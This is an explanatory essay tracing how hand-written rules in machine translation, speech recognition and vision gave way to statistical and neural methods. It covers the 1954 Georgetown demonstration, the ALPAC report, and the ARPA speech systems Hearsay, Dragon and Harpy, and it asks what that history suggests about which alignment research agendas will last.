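# How machine translation, speech recognition and computer vision were solved by methods from outside, and what this implies for AI alignment research

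## Three problems that resisted decades of expert work

Machine translation, speech recognition and computer vision are among the oldest branches of artificial intelligence research. For decades, most researchers in all three fields wrote programs based on what linguists, phoneticians or specialists in images knew about the problem. Progress was slow. Programs that learned from examples then replaced most of this hand-coded knowledge, using mathematics from information theory and statistics and later from neural-network research.

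This history also interests AI alignment researchers, who try to make advanced AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. They follow several agendas, and a later method could make some of these obsolete. The fate of earlier work in translation, speech and vision is therefore relevant to where research effort should be directed now.

Researchers in these fields knew that progress was slow. In the mid-1960s, after 20 years of intensive speech research, Lindgren wrote in *Machine recognition of human language* that machines able to recognise natural speech seemed "still far away". Three decades later, Knoblock (1996) still called high-quality automatic translation "an elusive goal" in *Statistical versus knowledge-based machine translation*. In vision, most leading researchers relied on measurements they had designed themselves until 2012.

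### A sentence, a sound wave and a photograph

A translation program has to turn a sentence in one language into a sentence with the same meaning in another. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Machine Translation*, a chapter of their textbook on language processing, give the example "The green witch arrived", which in Spanish becomes "Llegó la bruja verde", literally "arrived the witch green". A program that translates one word at a time gets the order wrong. Choosing the words is even harder. English "leg" is *jambe* in French for a person, *patte* for an animal, *pied* for a chair and *étape* for a journey, and only the rest of the text shows which one is right.

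A speech recogniser has to turn a sound wave into words, such as "It's time for lunch!" The usual first step is to cut the recording into overlapping windows of about 25 milliseconds, starting every 10 milliseconds, and measure the energy at different frequencies in each. Two seconds of speech give about 200 lists of measurements, which the program must turn into four words. The same words give different lists for different speakers, and fluent speakers rarely pause between words.

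Speech recognition is much easier in some settings than in others. *Automatic Speech Recognition* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes a 1952 Bell Labs machine that recognised the ten digits from a single speaker with 97 to 99 percent accuracy. Researchers now usually report the word error rate, which is the number of words a recogniser substitutes, omits or inserts, divided by the number of words spoken. Around 2023–24, good systems had an error rate of 1.4 percent on clearly read English audiobooks and 25.5 percent on dinner parties recorded with distant microphones.

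In computer vision, the input is a photograph, which a computer stores as a grid of numbers for brightness and colour. Cadence's *Deep Understanding, Not Just Deep Vision* describes a street scene that Jitendra Malik, a vision researcher at Berkeley, used in a 2017 talk. A person sits on a bench with an accordion and a bag that seems to contain money, while a woman with bags walks away. The basic task is to attach labels such as "person", "bench" and "accordion". If the photographer takes one step to the left, nearly every number in the grid changes, but the labels stay the same. Working out that the musician is playing for money is a further problem. Most of the history concerns the labels, since object recognition was "a flagship research topic" (Li and Krishna, 2022, *Searching for Computer Vision North Stars*).

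All three problems are solved in the sense that programs now do these jobs well enough for everyday use, which hand-written programs managed only in narrow settings such as weather reports. But Jurafsky and Martin consider the transcription of any speaker in any environment far from solved. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a yearly contest for translation systems. Professional annotators rated the output for 15 language pairs, and the human reference translations reached the top group in only six of them. The best systems still struggled with specialised terms and non-standard writing.

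### Rules, parameters and unseen examples

A programmer who knows Spanish can write a rule that puts the adjective after the noun when translating from English. The rule correctly turns "green witch" into "bruja verde", but it also turns "good idea" into "idea buena", where a Spanish speaker would normally say "buena idea". The programmer therefore adds an exception for *bueno*, and then others, some of which depend on the noun or on the shade of meaning. Such a program is a hand-engineered system, which means that experts write its rules or measurements and it does not learn them from examples.

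The alternative is to have the program estimate a number from examples. Suppose a large body of parallel text (the same text in two languages, matched sentence by sentence) contains 1,000 cases of "green" before a noun, and the Spanish side puts *verde* after the noun in 980 of them. The program stores 0.98. For "good", it might store 0.30. Each stored number is a parameter, a number in a model that is set by training on examples. Nobody has to explain why the two adjectives differ. Hutchins (2014) points out in *The history of machine translation in a nutshell* that statistical methods do not even require researchers to know the languages in any depth.

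Such a program still relies on some expertise, because somebody decided that the position of the adjective was worth counting. Later systems increasingly also learned from the data which features to use.

Rules need no collection of examples, which mattered when little text was machine-readable, and a person can read a faulty rule and correct it. Their weakness is that people cannot state much of what they know. According to Scientific American's *Springtime for AI*, most knowledge of the world has never been written down as explicit tasks, which is the form a program needs. Almost anyone can recognise an accordion, but it is very hard to write down how in terms of pixel values.

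A program that learned only by storing its example sentence pairs would translate those sentences perfectly and fail on new ones. Researchers therefore split their examples into a training set, which they use to set the program's parameters, and a test set, which they keep back to measure performance. Hand-written rules also need to be tested on new examples. The first public demonstration of machine translation, in 1954, used a very restricted vocabulary and grammar, so its success was weak evidence of how well the system would translate other sentences.

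Test data has become harder to keep out of training now that companies train models on much of the web. For WMT25, the organisers collected recent material, including news articles from February 2025, and commissioned new human translations of it. In *Open ASR Leaderboard*, a public ranking of speech recognisers, Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues (2025) concede that they cannot fully rule out training on the test recordings. They use several datasets for each task so that a suspiciously good result on one stands out.

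### Bayes' rule in one example

The statistical systems rest on conditional probability. P(A | B), the probability of A given B, is the share of the cases with B in which A also holds:

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

Since P(A and B) also equals P(B | A) × P(A), it follows that

P(A | B) = P(B | A) × P(A) / P(B)

This is Bayes' rule. It is useful because P(B | A) is often easier to estimate than P(A | B).

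Suppose a speech recogniser has transcribed "It's time for", and the next word is blurred and could be "lunch" or "launch". Assume, with invented figures, that of 1,000 people who begin this way, 900 go on to say "lunch" and 100 say "launch". The blurred sound comes out 20 percent of the time when people say "lunch" and 60 percent of the time when they say "launch", so the sound alone favours "launch" by three to one. But 20 percent of 900 is 180, and 60 percent of 100 is 60. Of the 240 people who produce the sound, 180 say "lunch", so the probability of "lunch" given the sound is 75 percent.

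That answer drew on two separate sources of knowledge. A language model estimates how often people say each word in this context, giving a probability to each possible next word and so to whole sentences. An acoustic model estimates how often each word produces this sound. Sarkar's *CMPT 413 Computational Linguistics* describes speech recognition this way. The division is useful in practice because only the acoustic model needs recordings with transcripts, while the language model can learn from plain text, which is far easier to collect. P(B) is the same for every candidate, so a program that only has to pick the most likely one can leave it out.

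Researchers call this the noisy-channel formulation. It treats the input as a garbled version of a hidden sentence and searches for the most probable original. It also applies to translation if one treats a French sentence, for example, as garbled English.

### What a neural network is

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple fixed function, such as one that turns negative values into zero. The units form layers, and each layer feeds the next. In a network for photographs, the first layer takes in the pixels and the last gives a score for each possible label. The weights usually start out random. In training, a program runs an example with a known answer through the network, measures the error, uses calculus to find whether raising each weight would increase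 or reduce that error, and shifts each weight a little in the direction that reduces it. For example, a network with a single weight of 0.5 and an input of 2 outputs 1. If the correct answer is 3, the squared error is 4. A larger weight would reduce the error, so training raises it, say to 0.9, which makes the output 1.8 and the squared error 1.44. Training a large network repeats this with billions of weights and enormous numbers of examples, and nobody can easily work out a rule from the resulting weights.

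A convolutional network applies the same small learned filters at every position in an image, so it can detect an edge or a wheel wherever one appears. A transformer computes the representation of each word or image patch from all the others at once. Large language models are transformers trained on very large amounts of text.

### Which methods led, and when

The table shows which kind of method led each field and uses two more terms. A hidden Markov model represents the observed signal as the output of an unseen sequence of states, with learned probabilities for each step. A visual feature is a measurement computed from an image, such as the directions of the edges in a patch.

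| Period | Translation | Speech recognition | Computer vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s–1960s | Bilingual dictionaries with hand-written word-order rules | Stored sound patterns for digits or single speech sounds | Hand-designed programs for characters and simple shapes |
| 1970s–1980s | Hand-written grammars that analyse the source sentence and convert its structure | Stored word patterns and expert-knowledge systems; hidden Markov models spread slowly | Edges and lines matched to geometric models of objects |
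| 1990s | Hand-written rules, with statistical models ahead in research by about 2000 | Hidden Markov models | Geometry, and statistical models of how objects look |
| 2000s | Statistical models of words and phrases | Hidden Markov models | Hand-designed visual features with a learned classifier |
| 2010s | Neural networks, from about the middle of the decade | Neural networks combined with hidden Markov models, later neural networks alone | Convolutional networks, from 2012 |
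| 2020s | Transformers, then large language models | Networks that combine convolution and transformers, often with a language model writing the text | Convolutional networks and transformers, including models trained on images and text together |

These dates mark when a method overtook its competitors, often long after its invention. Two laboratories applied hidden Markov models to speech around 1972, but the models became dominant only by the 1990s. Neural alternatives appeared by about 1990 and overtook the standard systems around 2012.

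The last row is based on recent results. Most entrants at WMT25 used large language models, and Google's general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro did best overall. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry in which language models draft and revise several translations, then vote on pairs of them. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) ranks that round's systems automatically and also places general-purpose models such as GPT 5.5 near the top. In speech, the best model on Srivastav and colleagues' English ranking in March 2026 had an average word error rate of 5.42 percent. The evidence at hand for vision is more limited, though Creative Strategies' *Robots That See, Part 1* also describes a move from convolutional networks to transformers.

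Newer methods have since displaced the statistical ones that beat hand-written rules. The first volume of Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (August 2026 release) is about large language models. Hidden Markov models and the noisy channel are in the appendix, along with context-free grammars and WordNet, a hand-built database of word meanings. The question of what happened to displaced work therefore applies to the statisticians' work as well as the linguists'.

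### Three possible verdicts

The experts' work was wasted if the eventual solution would have arrived just as soon without it. It was useful but replaceable if later researchers drew on it but could have got the same help elsewhere with modest effort. It was necessary if the solution would otherwise have come much later or not at all.

All of these are claims about what would otherwise have happened, so the evidence can only be indirect. In the review *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition*, Reddy, Xuedong Huang and James Baker explain that the first neural recognisers to beat the older systems kept the hidden Markov model and replaced one component inside it. Decades of earlier technique carried over directly, which is evidence against the view that the earlier work was wasted. Later networks transcribe speech without a hidden Markov model, so the technique was replaceable at least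 by then. It is much harder to say whether the field would have reached those networks as quickly without the hybrid systems that came first.

Later researchers may also find a project's rules worthless but use its recordings or scoring method for decades. Work that later proved worthless was not necessarily a bad choice at the time. Someone working on translation in 1975, with a slow computer and hardly any parallel text, may have had nothing better to try.

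### What "outside" means

An outside method comes from people or a theory that the field's mainstream did not consider central to its problem. Hidden Markov models fit this description fairly well. Linguists knew that even formal grammars much richer than these models could not fully capture a natural language, and Reddy and his co-authors recall that artificial intelligence experts doubted such simple models could represent higher-level knowledge. Neural networks fit the description in computer vision, where the mainstream before 2012 did not expect them to compete with hand-designed features on real photographs.

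How far each solution came from outside is disputed. Warren Weaver of the Rockefeller Foundation helped start research on machine translation with a 1949 memorandum, which according to Hutchins already drew on wartime code-breaking and Claude Shannon's information theory. On that view, the IBM group that built statistical translation systems around 1990 was returning to one of the field's first ideas, although it took its mathematics directly from its own work on speech recognition.

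James Baker learned of hidden Markov models from the work of statisticians in Princeton, but he applied them to speech as a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon, one of the main centres of speech research. In computer vision, convolutional networks go back to a design that Kunihiko Fukushima based on studies of the visual cortex in cats and monkeys. Yann LeCun and colleagues later trained such networks to read images of handwritten digits. They were working on a vision problem, so they count as outsiders only if one defines computer vision by the community that held its main conferences rather than by its problem.

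## Translation by hand-written rules and the 1966 ALPAC report

### From English to Spanish in four steps

A fully developed rule-based program takes four steps to translate "The green witch arrived" into Spanish. First, it looks up each word in a dictionary. "Green" has two entries, the adjective *verde* and a noun for part of a golf course. "Witch" gives *bruja*, a feminine noun, and "arrived" gives *llegar*, with a note that the verb is in the past tense. Next, the program analyzes the grammar. One rule allows an article, an adjective and a noun to form a noun phrase, and another allows a noun phrase and a verb to form a sentence. Only the adjective "green" fits these rules, so the program discards the noun entry.

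The transfer step converts the English structure into a Spanish one. It moves the adjective after the noun, and it moves the subject after the verb because "arrive" belongs to a class of verbs that often come before their subjects in Spanish. The generation step then chooses *la* because *bruja* is feminine, and *llegó* because the subject is singular and the tense is past. The output is "Llegó la bruja verde".

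Many programs did less analysis than this, and some attempted more. In *Machine Translation over Fifty Years*, Hutchins distinguishes three designs. A direct system translates from one particular language into another with as little analysis as possible. The University of Washington's Russian-English system was essentially a huge dictionary whose entries included instructions for reordering nearby words. A transfer system follows the four steps above. An interlingual system analyses the sentence further, into a representation of its meaning that belongs to neither language, and generates the translation from that.

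The interlingual design is attractive when there are many languages. Nine languages make 72 directions of translation, so direct systems would require 72 programs, while an interlingual system needs only nine analysers and nine generators. A transfer system can also reuse its analysers and generators, but it still needs 72 transfer components. In practice the interlingual design disappointed its developers. A group in Grenoble worked on Russian-French translation from 1960 to 1971, but its intermediate language covered only grammatical relations, and the program still translated individual words with a bilingual dictionary. The program produced nothing if the analysis failed at any level, and even a successful analysis often discarded details of the original wording that would have helped in choosing a natural translation. By the mid-1970s many researchers thought the transfer design was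 more promising.

### Six rules and 250 dictionary entries

The 1954 demonstration was far simpler than any of this. Leon Dostert of Georgetown University had persuaded IBM to collaborate, and on 7 January they showed reporters in New York a computer that translated Russian into English. Hutchins reconstructs the program in *The first public demonstration of machine translation*. It had 250 dictionary entries, for word stems and endings, and six rules that could swap two words, choose between two translations, or insert or omit a word.

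Numbers attached to the dictionary entries triggered the rules. The Russian for "major general" puts the words in the opposite order, *gyeneral mayor*. *Mayor* carried the number 110, which made the program go back and look for a 21. *Gyeneral* carried a 21, so the program printed the two words in reverse. The preposition *o* can mean "about" or "of", and its number made the program go back and look for either 241 or 242. *Nauka* ("science") carried 242, so the program chose "of" and printed "science of".

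This worked because the linguist Paul Garvin and his colleagues knew which sentences the program would have to translate. Hutchins collected 65 of them, and many are nearly identical to one another, such as "They prepare TNT out of coal" and "TNT is prepared out of coal." Newspapers preferred the few on general subjects, such as "We transmit thoughts by means of speech." Reporters were impressed that the operator knew no Russian.

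Dostert called the experiment "a Kitty Hawk of electronic translation", after the site of the Wright brothers' first flights. He predicted that computers might translate several languages in important fields within five years, perhaps three, and that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words. IBM warned in its press release that even this small fragment of two languages had taken two and a half times as many computer instructions as simulating the flight of a guided missile, but few newspapers repeated the warning. The demonstration brought large-scale funding in the United States and prompted projects elsewhere, including in the Soviet Union.

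### The box in the pen

MIT hired Yehoshua Bar-Hillel in 1951 as the field's first paid researcher, but by the end of the decade he thought the field's main goal was an illusion. Bar-Hillel (1960), in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, describes a boy who looks for his toy box and finally finds it: "The box was in the pen." Any reader of English knows that this pen is a playpen because a toy box does not fit inside a writing pen, but a dictionary and a grammar do not contain that fact.

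Nearby words don't always show which meaning of "pen" is intended. A program could choose the writing pen, *plume* in French, whenever "inkstand" occurs nearby, but Bar-Hillel points out that this gives the right answer for "The pen was in the inkstand" and the wrong one for "The inkstand was in the pen". If a programmer adds a rule that a pen with something in it is a playpen, the program handles the box and the inkstand but fails on "The ink was in the pen". An exception for liquids fixes that sentence but fails when someone spills milk in a playpen. Each new rule changes the outcome in cases that earlier rules had already settled.

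Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually replied that one could give the machine the missing knowledge. He answered that the machine would need a universal encyclopedia, an idea he called "utterly chimerical", and that even this would not be enough. Someone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end. People infer such facts when they need them, and nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine do the same.

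He admitted that he had no idea how often such sentences occur, and that whole scientific articles might contain none. He was therefore arguing only against the goal of translation as good as a qualified human's with no human involved. He favoured machines that produced drafts for an editor, and thought the hope of full automation was delaying them. He also warned against what others had called the "80% fallacy", which here meant mistaking a large cut in the number of possible renderings for most of the work. A program might reduce the renderings of a twenty-word Russian sentence from tens of thousands to about eighty, but that can still leave four words with three candidates each (3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81), and he expected those four to take many times the effort of all the others.

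Bar-Hillel was right about the programs of his time but wrong to claim that no "imaginable" program could choose the right meaning of "pen". Large language models now do this without a hand-written encyclopedia.

Grammar rules also interfere with one another. A program that can analyse "green witch" will eventually need a rule for pairs of nouns, such as "village witch". Once it has that rule, it must also consider reading "green" as a noun, as in a golf green. Six rules form 15 pairs that might interact. Church and Hovy (1993), in *Good Applications for Crummy Machine Translation*, quote a count of about 900 rules for the analysis stage of a Japanese system, which form more than 400,000 pairs. Most of these pairs never cause trouble, but the developers have to find the ones that do. In a Canadian government trial of a commercial program, a rule put an article before French noun phrases.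 This is usually correct, but not in tables, and the editor had to delete the article from every entry in a very long list of crop varieties. Hutchins writes that developers of the early direct systems soon found their word-order rules "too complex and increasingly ad hoc".

### What ALPAC compared

By 1964 the US Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation and the CIA had paid for about a decade of research and wanted advice, so the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC). John Pierce of Bell Laboratories, who would later attack speech recognition research in a 1969 letter, chaired it. The other members were the psychologist John Carroll, the computer scientist Alan Perlis, the linguists Eric Hamp and (until December 1964) Charles Hockett, and two former machine translation researchers, David Hays and Anthony Oettinger.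 Hutchins notes in *ALPAC* (1996) that Hays and Oettinger had become disillusioned with the field's progress.

ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) is largely a study of the market for translation. The committee found no shortage of translators. One government service, the Joint Publications Research Service (JPRS), had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month. A machine therefore had to be cheaper, faster or better than readily available translators. The obvious test case was the Air Force's Foreign Technology Division in Ohio. A computer there translated about 100,000 Russian words per working day, and staff then edited the output.

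| Method | Cost per 1,000 Russian words | Quality, as rated by ALPAC |
|---|---|---|
| JPRS translators | $21.60 | Fair |
| Other contractors | $33 | Fair to good |
| Air Force staff translators | $40 | Good |
| Machine output, edited | $36 | Fair |
| Machine output, unedited | $7.63 | Unsatisfactory |

The $36 excludes overheads and equipment costs, so the true figure was higher. Later summaries often say ALPAC found machine translation "twice as expensive" as human translation, which is roughly true only in comparison with JPRS.

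Machine translation was also slow. An edited translation took 109 days on average, or 44 if it was urgent. Contractors needed about 75 days for a document of average length, and JPRS promised 50 pages in 15 days. Most of the delay came not from the computer but from waiting for editing, or for staff to assemble the final copy with its figures and equations.

Carroll tested translation quality using 144 sentences from a Russian book, each in six English versions, three by people and three by machines. Eighteen Harvard students who knew no Russian and 18 readers who knew Russian rated each sentence for intelligibility on a nine-point scale. The students' average ratings were between 7.36 and 8.30 for the human translations and between 4.73 and 5.72 for the machine translations. A score of 5 meant that the general idea became clear "only after considerable study". To measure accuracy, the raters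 then read the original, or for the students a careful translation of it, and judged how much it added to what they had understood. The translations ranked in almost the same order on both measures.

In another test, 23 translators averaged 8.7 words a minute both when they translated from scratch and when they corrected machine output, so editing saved no time overall. But the four fastest translators produced 34 percent less when they edited, and the four slowest produced 37 percent more.

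Unedited output was cheap to produce, but its readers paid for it in time. ALPAC expressed the saving S per 1,000 words as

S = C_H − C_M − W × N × (T_M − T_H)

where C_H and C_M are the costs of human and machine translation, W is a reader's hourly pay, N is the number of readers, and T_M and T_H are the hours needed to read 1,000 words of each. Carroll's raters had taken about twice as long over machine output, so with pay of $10 an hour the formula becomes

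S = 21.60 − 7.63 − 10 × N × (0.16 − 0.08) = 13.97 − 0.80 × N

Machine translation saves money only if a text has 17 or fewer readers, and loses money beyond that. One agency normally distributed 175 copies. If each copy had one reader, the loss would be about $126 per 1,000 words, although the committee suspected that some translations "are never read".

### What ALPAC recommended

The committee saw "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". It put government spending on the research so far at $19.8 million, of which $11.9 million came from the Department of Defense, $6.6 million from the National Science Foundation and $1.3 million from the CIA. The government spent about $13 million a year on translation in total.

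ALPAC wanted the government to support computational linguistics "as science", whether or not it ever helped translators. It considered the effect on linguistics the most important result of the translation projects. In the mid-1950s most linguists believed that ordinary sentences were grammatically unambiguous, but computer parsing showed otherwise. Some officials feared that readers would overlook this part of the report, so Pierce added a statement asking for $2.5 to $3 million a year for four or five research centres, on the grounds that small-scale experiments had proved "seriously deceptive".

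The other recommendations concerned practical help for human translators. At a West German military agency in Mannheim, a computer printed a glossary of the technical terms in each text. In a test, translators without the glossary took 66 percent longer on average, and those with it made a third fewer errors. The test involved only four people, but the approach was cheap and already in use.

### How fair the report was

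Hutchins accepts that the translations were poor and that the government had received little for its money. His main objection is that ALPAC considered only the US government's need for English translations of Russian documents. Canada and the European Communities had to translate between several languages and could not find enough translators, so the argument that nobody needed the machines did not apply there.

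He also objects to ALPAC's comparison of recent systems with the 1954 demonstration. ALPAC printed output from four recent systems and remarked that the sentences from 1954 were more readable. This is not evidence that machine translation had become worse, because the recent systems had been given an unprepared article on space biology, and two of them were experimental prototypes, which ALPAC did not mention. In the committee's defence, it called the early results "deceptively encouraging", so it was partly warning against demonstrations.

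Hutchins finds ALPAC's summary of the evidence on editing machine output one-sided. Eight translators had found editing harder than ordinary translation, eight had found it easier and six saw no difference, yet the main text quotes one unhappy translator at length. He also thinks American spending on machine translation research was closer to $12 or 13 million. ALPAC's total included $59,000 for the committee itself, $1.36 million for linguistic research in Pennsylvania that even contemporaries did not regard as machine translation, and Air Force grants that went largely into computer equipment.

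ALPAC's appendices show another weakness in its report. The committee asked why the Air Force paid more for its machine-aided translations than "superior" ones from JPRS would cost. The judgment that JPRS translations were superior rested on seven editors' rankings of ten documents. The statistical test could not rule out chance, and the lowest-ranked Air Force document was a rough draft by a human translator.

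The report ended most American work on machine translation for over a decade, though the decline had already begun. Georgetown had received no money since 1963, and Harvard's project had ended in 1964. In *Science*, Nelson (1967) named Texas, Georgetown and the CIA among the few American institutions that still had projects. It is hard to say how much progress was lost in that decade. Most of the groups wrote rules, but researchers at the RAND Corporation had also used statistical analysis to extract glossaries and grammatical information from a large body of Russian physics texts, an approach closer to the one that eventually worked.

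### Useful but limited systems

ALPAC counted a program as machine translation only if nobody had to edit the output. Twenty years later, the field had still achieved very little by that standard, at least for unrestricted text. But many users had lower standards or easier texts to translate.

Weather forecasts are among the easiest texts to translate. They use so few words and sentence patterns that a hand-written dictionary and grammar can cover nearly all of them. The University of Montreal's Météo system began translating Canadian forecasts from English into French in 1976, with doubtful sentences passed to a human translator. Church and Hovy report that it translated about 80 percent of its input without human help at first, and 97 percent of some 20 million words a year by the early 1990s. Much of this improvement came from cleaner communication lines, since garbled input had caused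 many of the failures.

The same group then tried aviation manuals, but its system could not handle their long strings of nouns. Before revision, machine translation cost less than human translation, but revising the output cost more than twice as much as revising a human translation, so the total was about a quarter higher. The project ended in 1981. Météo's success had depended on the relative simplicity of weather forecasts, and its methods did not extend to the harder text of the manuals.

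Systran took on general text and accepted lower quality. Its inventor, Peter Toma, had worked on the Georgetown project, and he based the program on what computers could do efficiently rather than on any linguistic theory. After the ALPAC report he found funding in West Germany. The US Air Force installed his Russian-English version in 1969 or 1970, and the European Commission started work on an English-French version in 1976. Pigott (1993), in *Systran Development at the EC Commission 1976 to 1992*, recalls that he was one of six translators assigned to improve it, and that the other five went back to their normal work after two months. An early output began with *sur l'autre main*, a word-for-word translation of "on the other hand". The fix was to enter the whole phrase in the dictionary as *d'autre part*, and to do the same for a great many other phrases.

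Such additions continued for more than ten years before the Commission could offer Systran for general use. Pigott spent much of his career on the system and is not neutral about its quality, but the figures for its use are informative. In 1993 the Commission used it to translate almost 1,500 texts a month, averaging six pages each. At Xerox, where technical writers kept to a restricted vocabulary and simple sentences in their manuals, Systran's output needed almost no editing. It was also good enough to serve as a benchmark for IBM's statistical system in the 1990s.

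During the 1980s the European Communities also paid for Eurotra, which was meant to surpass systems like Systran. It was a transfer system for all the Community languages, with a very abstract analysis of grammar and meaning and no human help during translation. The design made no direct use of knowledge about the world, so it could not handle sentences like Bar-Hillel's. Its managers also put off deciding how to evaluate the results until towards the end of each phase. Church and Hovy think this reluctance to measure usefulness harmed the field. By the end of the 1980s no working system was in sight and the project ended. It had encouraged research in computational linguistics across Europe, but the Commission's staff went on using Systran.

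## Speech recognition from expert knowledge to hidden Markov models

### Where one sound ends and the next begins

Translation programs receive text that is already divided into words, but speech has no such divisions. *State of the Art in Continuous Speech Recognition*, a review from the mid-1990s, illustrates this with the phrase "grey whales". A plot of the frequencies in a recording of the phrase shows no gap between the two words and no clear boundaries between phonemes, the basic speech sounds of a language (English has about 40). Both words contain the same vowel, but it looks different in each because the tongue and lips move into it from an *r* in the first and from a *w* in the second.

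Many early recognisers nevertheless worked in stages, first finding the phonemes, then assembling these into words and the words into sentences (Paul, 1990, *Speech Recognition Using Hidden Markov Models*). Errors in the first stage were a serious problem. "Grey whales" has seven phonemes, and a program that labels each one correctly nine times out of ten gets all seven right only 48 percent of the time (0.9 to the seventh power). Other programs skipped phonemes and compared each word with stored recordings, stretching or compressing time to make them fit. These programs needed at least one recording of every word.

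Often, several phrases match the same sounds well. In *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues describe a listener who cannot distinguish "till" from "tell" or "rings" from "brings". This leaves four candidates, including "till Bob rings" and "tell Bob brings", and the listener needs grammar and the situation to choose between them.

### Pierce's letter

John Pierce, who had chaired ALPAC, thought this problem would keep the field from reaching its main goal. In a 1969 letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*, he argued that people understand speech largely by guessing what the speaker is likely to say. *Whither Speech Recognition?* (Furui 古井, 2015), which borrows the letter's title, recounts Pierce's example of a conversation on a noisy train, which a native English speaker can follow but a foreigner fluent in English cannot. Pierce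 concluded that no machine could type out general speech unless it had a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of the language.

Pierce accepted that systems for small vocabularies and few speakers were possible, and put their accuracy at about 95 percent, but he saw no profitable use for them. He also attacked the researchers, most of whom he thought behaved like "mad inventors" and learned nothing solid from their experiments. Bell Laboratories, where he was a research director, stopped its work on speech recognition and resumed it only several years later, when the Japanese telephone company NTT sent a researcher named Itakura there.

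Pierce's main argument applied to a machine that must transcribe anything anybody says. A machine that only answers questions about a library catalogue has an easier task, because its designers know in advance that most sequences of words will never occur. It can also guess with far less knowledge.

### The ARPA programme

In 1971 the US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) began a five-year programme based on this idea, called Speech Understanding Research. Lawrence Roberts, who ran the agency's computing office, wanted a system that could recognise 10,000 words spoken by anyone. A study group under Allen Newell of Carnegie Mellon University recommended 1,000 words on a restricted subject. Roberts committed $3 million a year.

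The study group's target was a system that would accept connected speech from many cooperative speakers of General American English, in a quiet room with a good microphone and slight tuning for each speaker. It could use an artificial grammar and a narrow task. It should misunderstand fewer than 10 percent of sentences, where a misheard word did not count as a misunderstanding if the system still carried out the right request. Processing should take a few times the length of the recording on a computer capable of 100 million instructions per second. The group gave such a system "a moderate chance of success" by 1976.

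The group also wanted researchers to use many more sources of knowledge. In its report, Reddy and his co-authors list six levels, from the raw acoustic signal through phonemes and words to sentences and meaning. Most of the contractors therefore hand-engineered systems that combined phonetics, grammar and facts about the task. They disagreed about how to combine these sources, and the two most different approaches both came from Carnegie Mellon.

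### Hearsay's modules and Dragon's network

Hearsay-II answered spoken questions about a collection of documents, such as "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?" Its developers divided its knowledge among independent modules. One classified short stretches of sound, another proposed words, and others checked the grammar or predicted the next word. The modules communicated only by posting hypotheses on a shared data structure called the blackboard. Each hypothesis had a position in time and a credibility score, and a module ran when a hypothesis it could use appeared.

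On the question about Feigenbaum and Feldman, for example, the program tried a sentence beginning "are you". One module predicted three words that the grammar allowed next. Another compared them with the sound, rejected "usually", and gave "regularly" a score of 25 and "always" a score of 15. The program later abandoned both guesses in favor of the correct sentence.

This design let a phonetician write one module and a grammarian another without knowing how the rest worked. But the module that proposed words from the sound found only about 75 percent of the words spoken, and each correct word competed with about 20 wrong ones. The order in which the program pursued its hypotheses therefore mattered. In one experiment by Erman and colleagues, the error rate was 29 percent when the program pursued the most promising hypotheses first, and 48 percent when it did not rank them.

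James Baker's Dragon system, described in his thesis, *Stochastic Modeling as a Means of Automatic Speech Recognition* (Baker, 1975), combined all the knowledge of grammar, pronunciations and sounds in one network. Each path through the network was a permitted sentence in one of its permitted pronunciations, and each step had a probability. Dragon compared every path with the recording, a hundredth of a second at a time, and chose the most probable one at the end. Because it did not have to settle on a particular phoneme or word early, a misleading stretch of sound could not rule out the right sentence.

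Baker tested Dragon on 102 utterances from five tasks, with vocabularies of between 24 and 194 words. It recognised 49 percent of the utterances completely and 83 percent of the 578 words. Hearsay-II's predecessor, Hearsay-I, did worse over a similar range of tasks. Reddy's *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* reports that it made errors in 69 percent of sentences and 45 percent of words. On chess moves, for which its developers had trained it carefully, Hearsay-I got only 7 percent of words wrong. Dragon was 5 to 10 times slower than Hearsay-I. By Baker's formula, Dragon took about 48 times as long as the utterance with the smallest network and 179 times as long with the largest.

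### Lowerre's comparison and Harpy

Dragon and Hearsay-I differed in so many ways that the test results alone could not show which differences mattered. Bruce Lowerre, another Carnegie Mellon student, analysed both systems' design choices in his thesis, *The Harpy speech recognition system* (1976), and built a third system from what he found.

| | Hearsay-I | Dragon | Harpy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the knowledge | Separate procedures | One network, with a probability for each step | One network, without those probabilities |
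| Search | The most promising partial sentence first, going back if it fails | All paths at once | All paths that score close to the best |
| Unit of time | Segments about as long as a phoneme or syllable | Hundredths of a second | Segments of varying length |

Harpy kept Dragon's network and its method of delaying decisions. It took from Hearsay-I the idea of grouping the signal into segments, which left fewer steps to compute. Lowerre also merged identical parts of the network and used partly automatic methods to learn pronunciations and sound patterns from recordings. He wrote rules for how neighbouring words change each other's sounds and applied them once, when building the network, rather than for every recording.

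His search method is now called beam search. After each segment, the program drops every path whose score falls more than a fixed amount below the best. It keeps few paths when one is clearly ahead, but keeps many and slows down when many have similar scores. Harpy's network for the 1,011-word document task had 15,000 nodes and took 13 hours to build. The program typically compared only about 3 percent of those nodes with each segment.

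The contractors tested their final systems in September 1976:

| System | Test sentences | Speakers | Sentences misunderstood | Million instructions per second of speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy (Carnegie Mellon) | 184 | 5 | 5% | 28 |
| Hearsay-II (Carnegie Mellon) | 22 | 1 | 9% or 26%, depending on the grammar | 85 |
| HWIM (Bolt Beranek and Newman) | 124 | 3 | 56% | 500 |
| System Development Corporation | 54 | 1 | 76% | 92 |

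Harpy got 91 percent of its sentences exactly right and was the only system that clearly met the targets. Part of its lead over HWIM and the System Development Corporation's system came from an easier task. Harpy's grammar allowed an average of 33 possible next words at each point, compared with 196 for HWIM and 105 for the other system.

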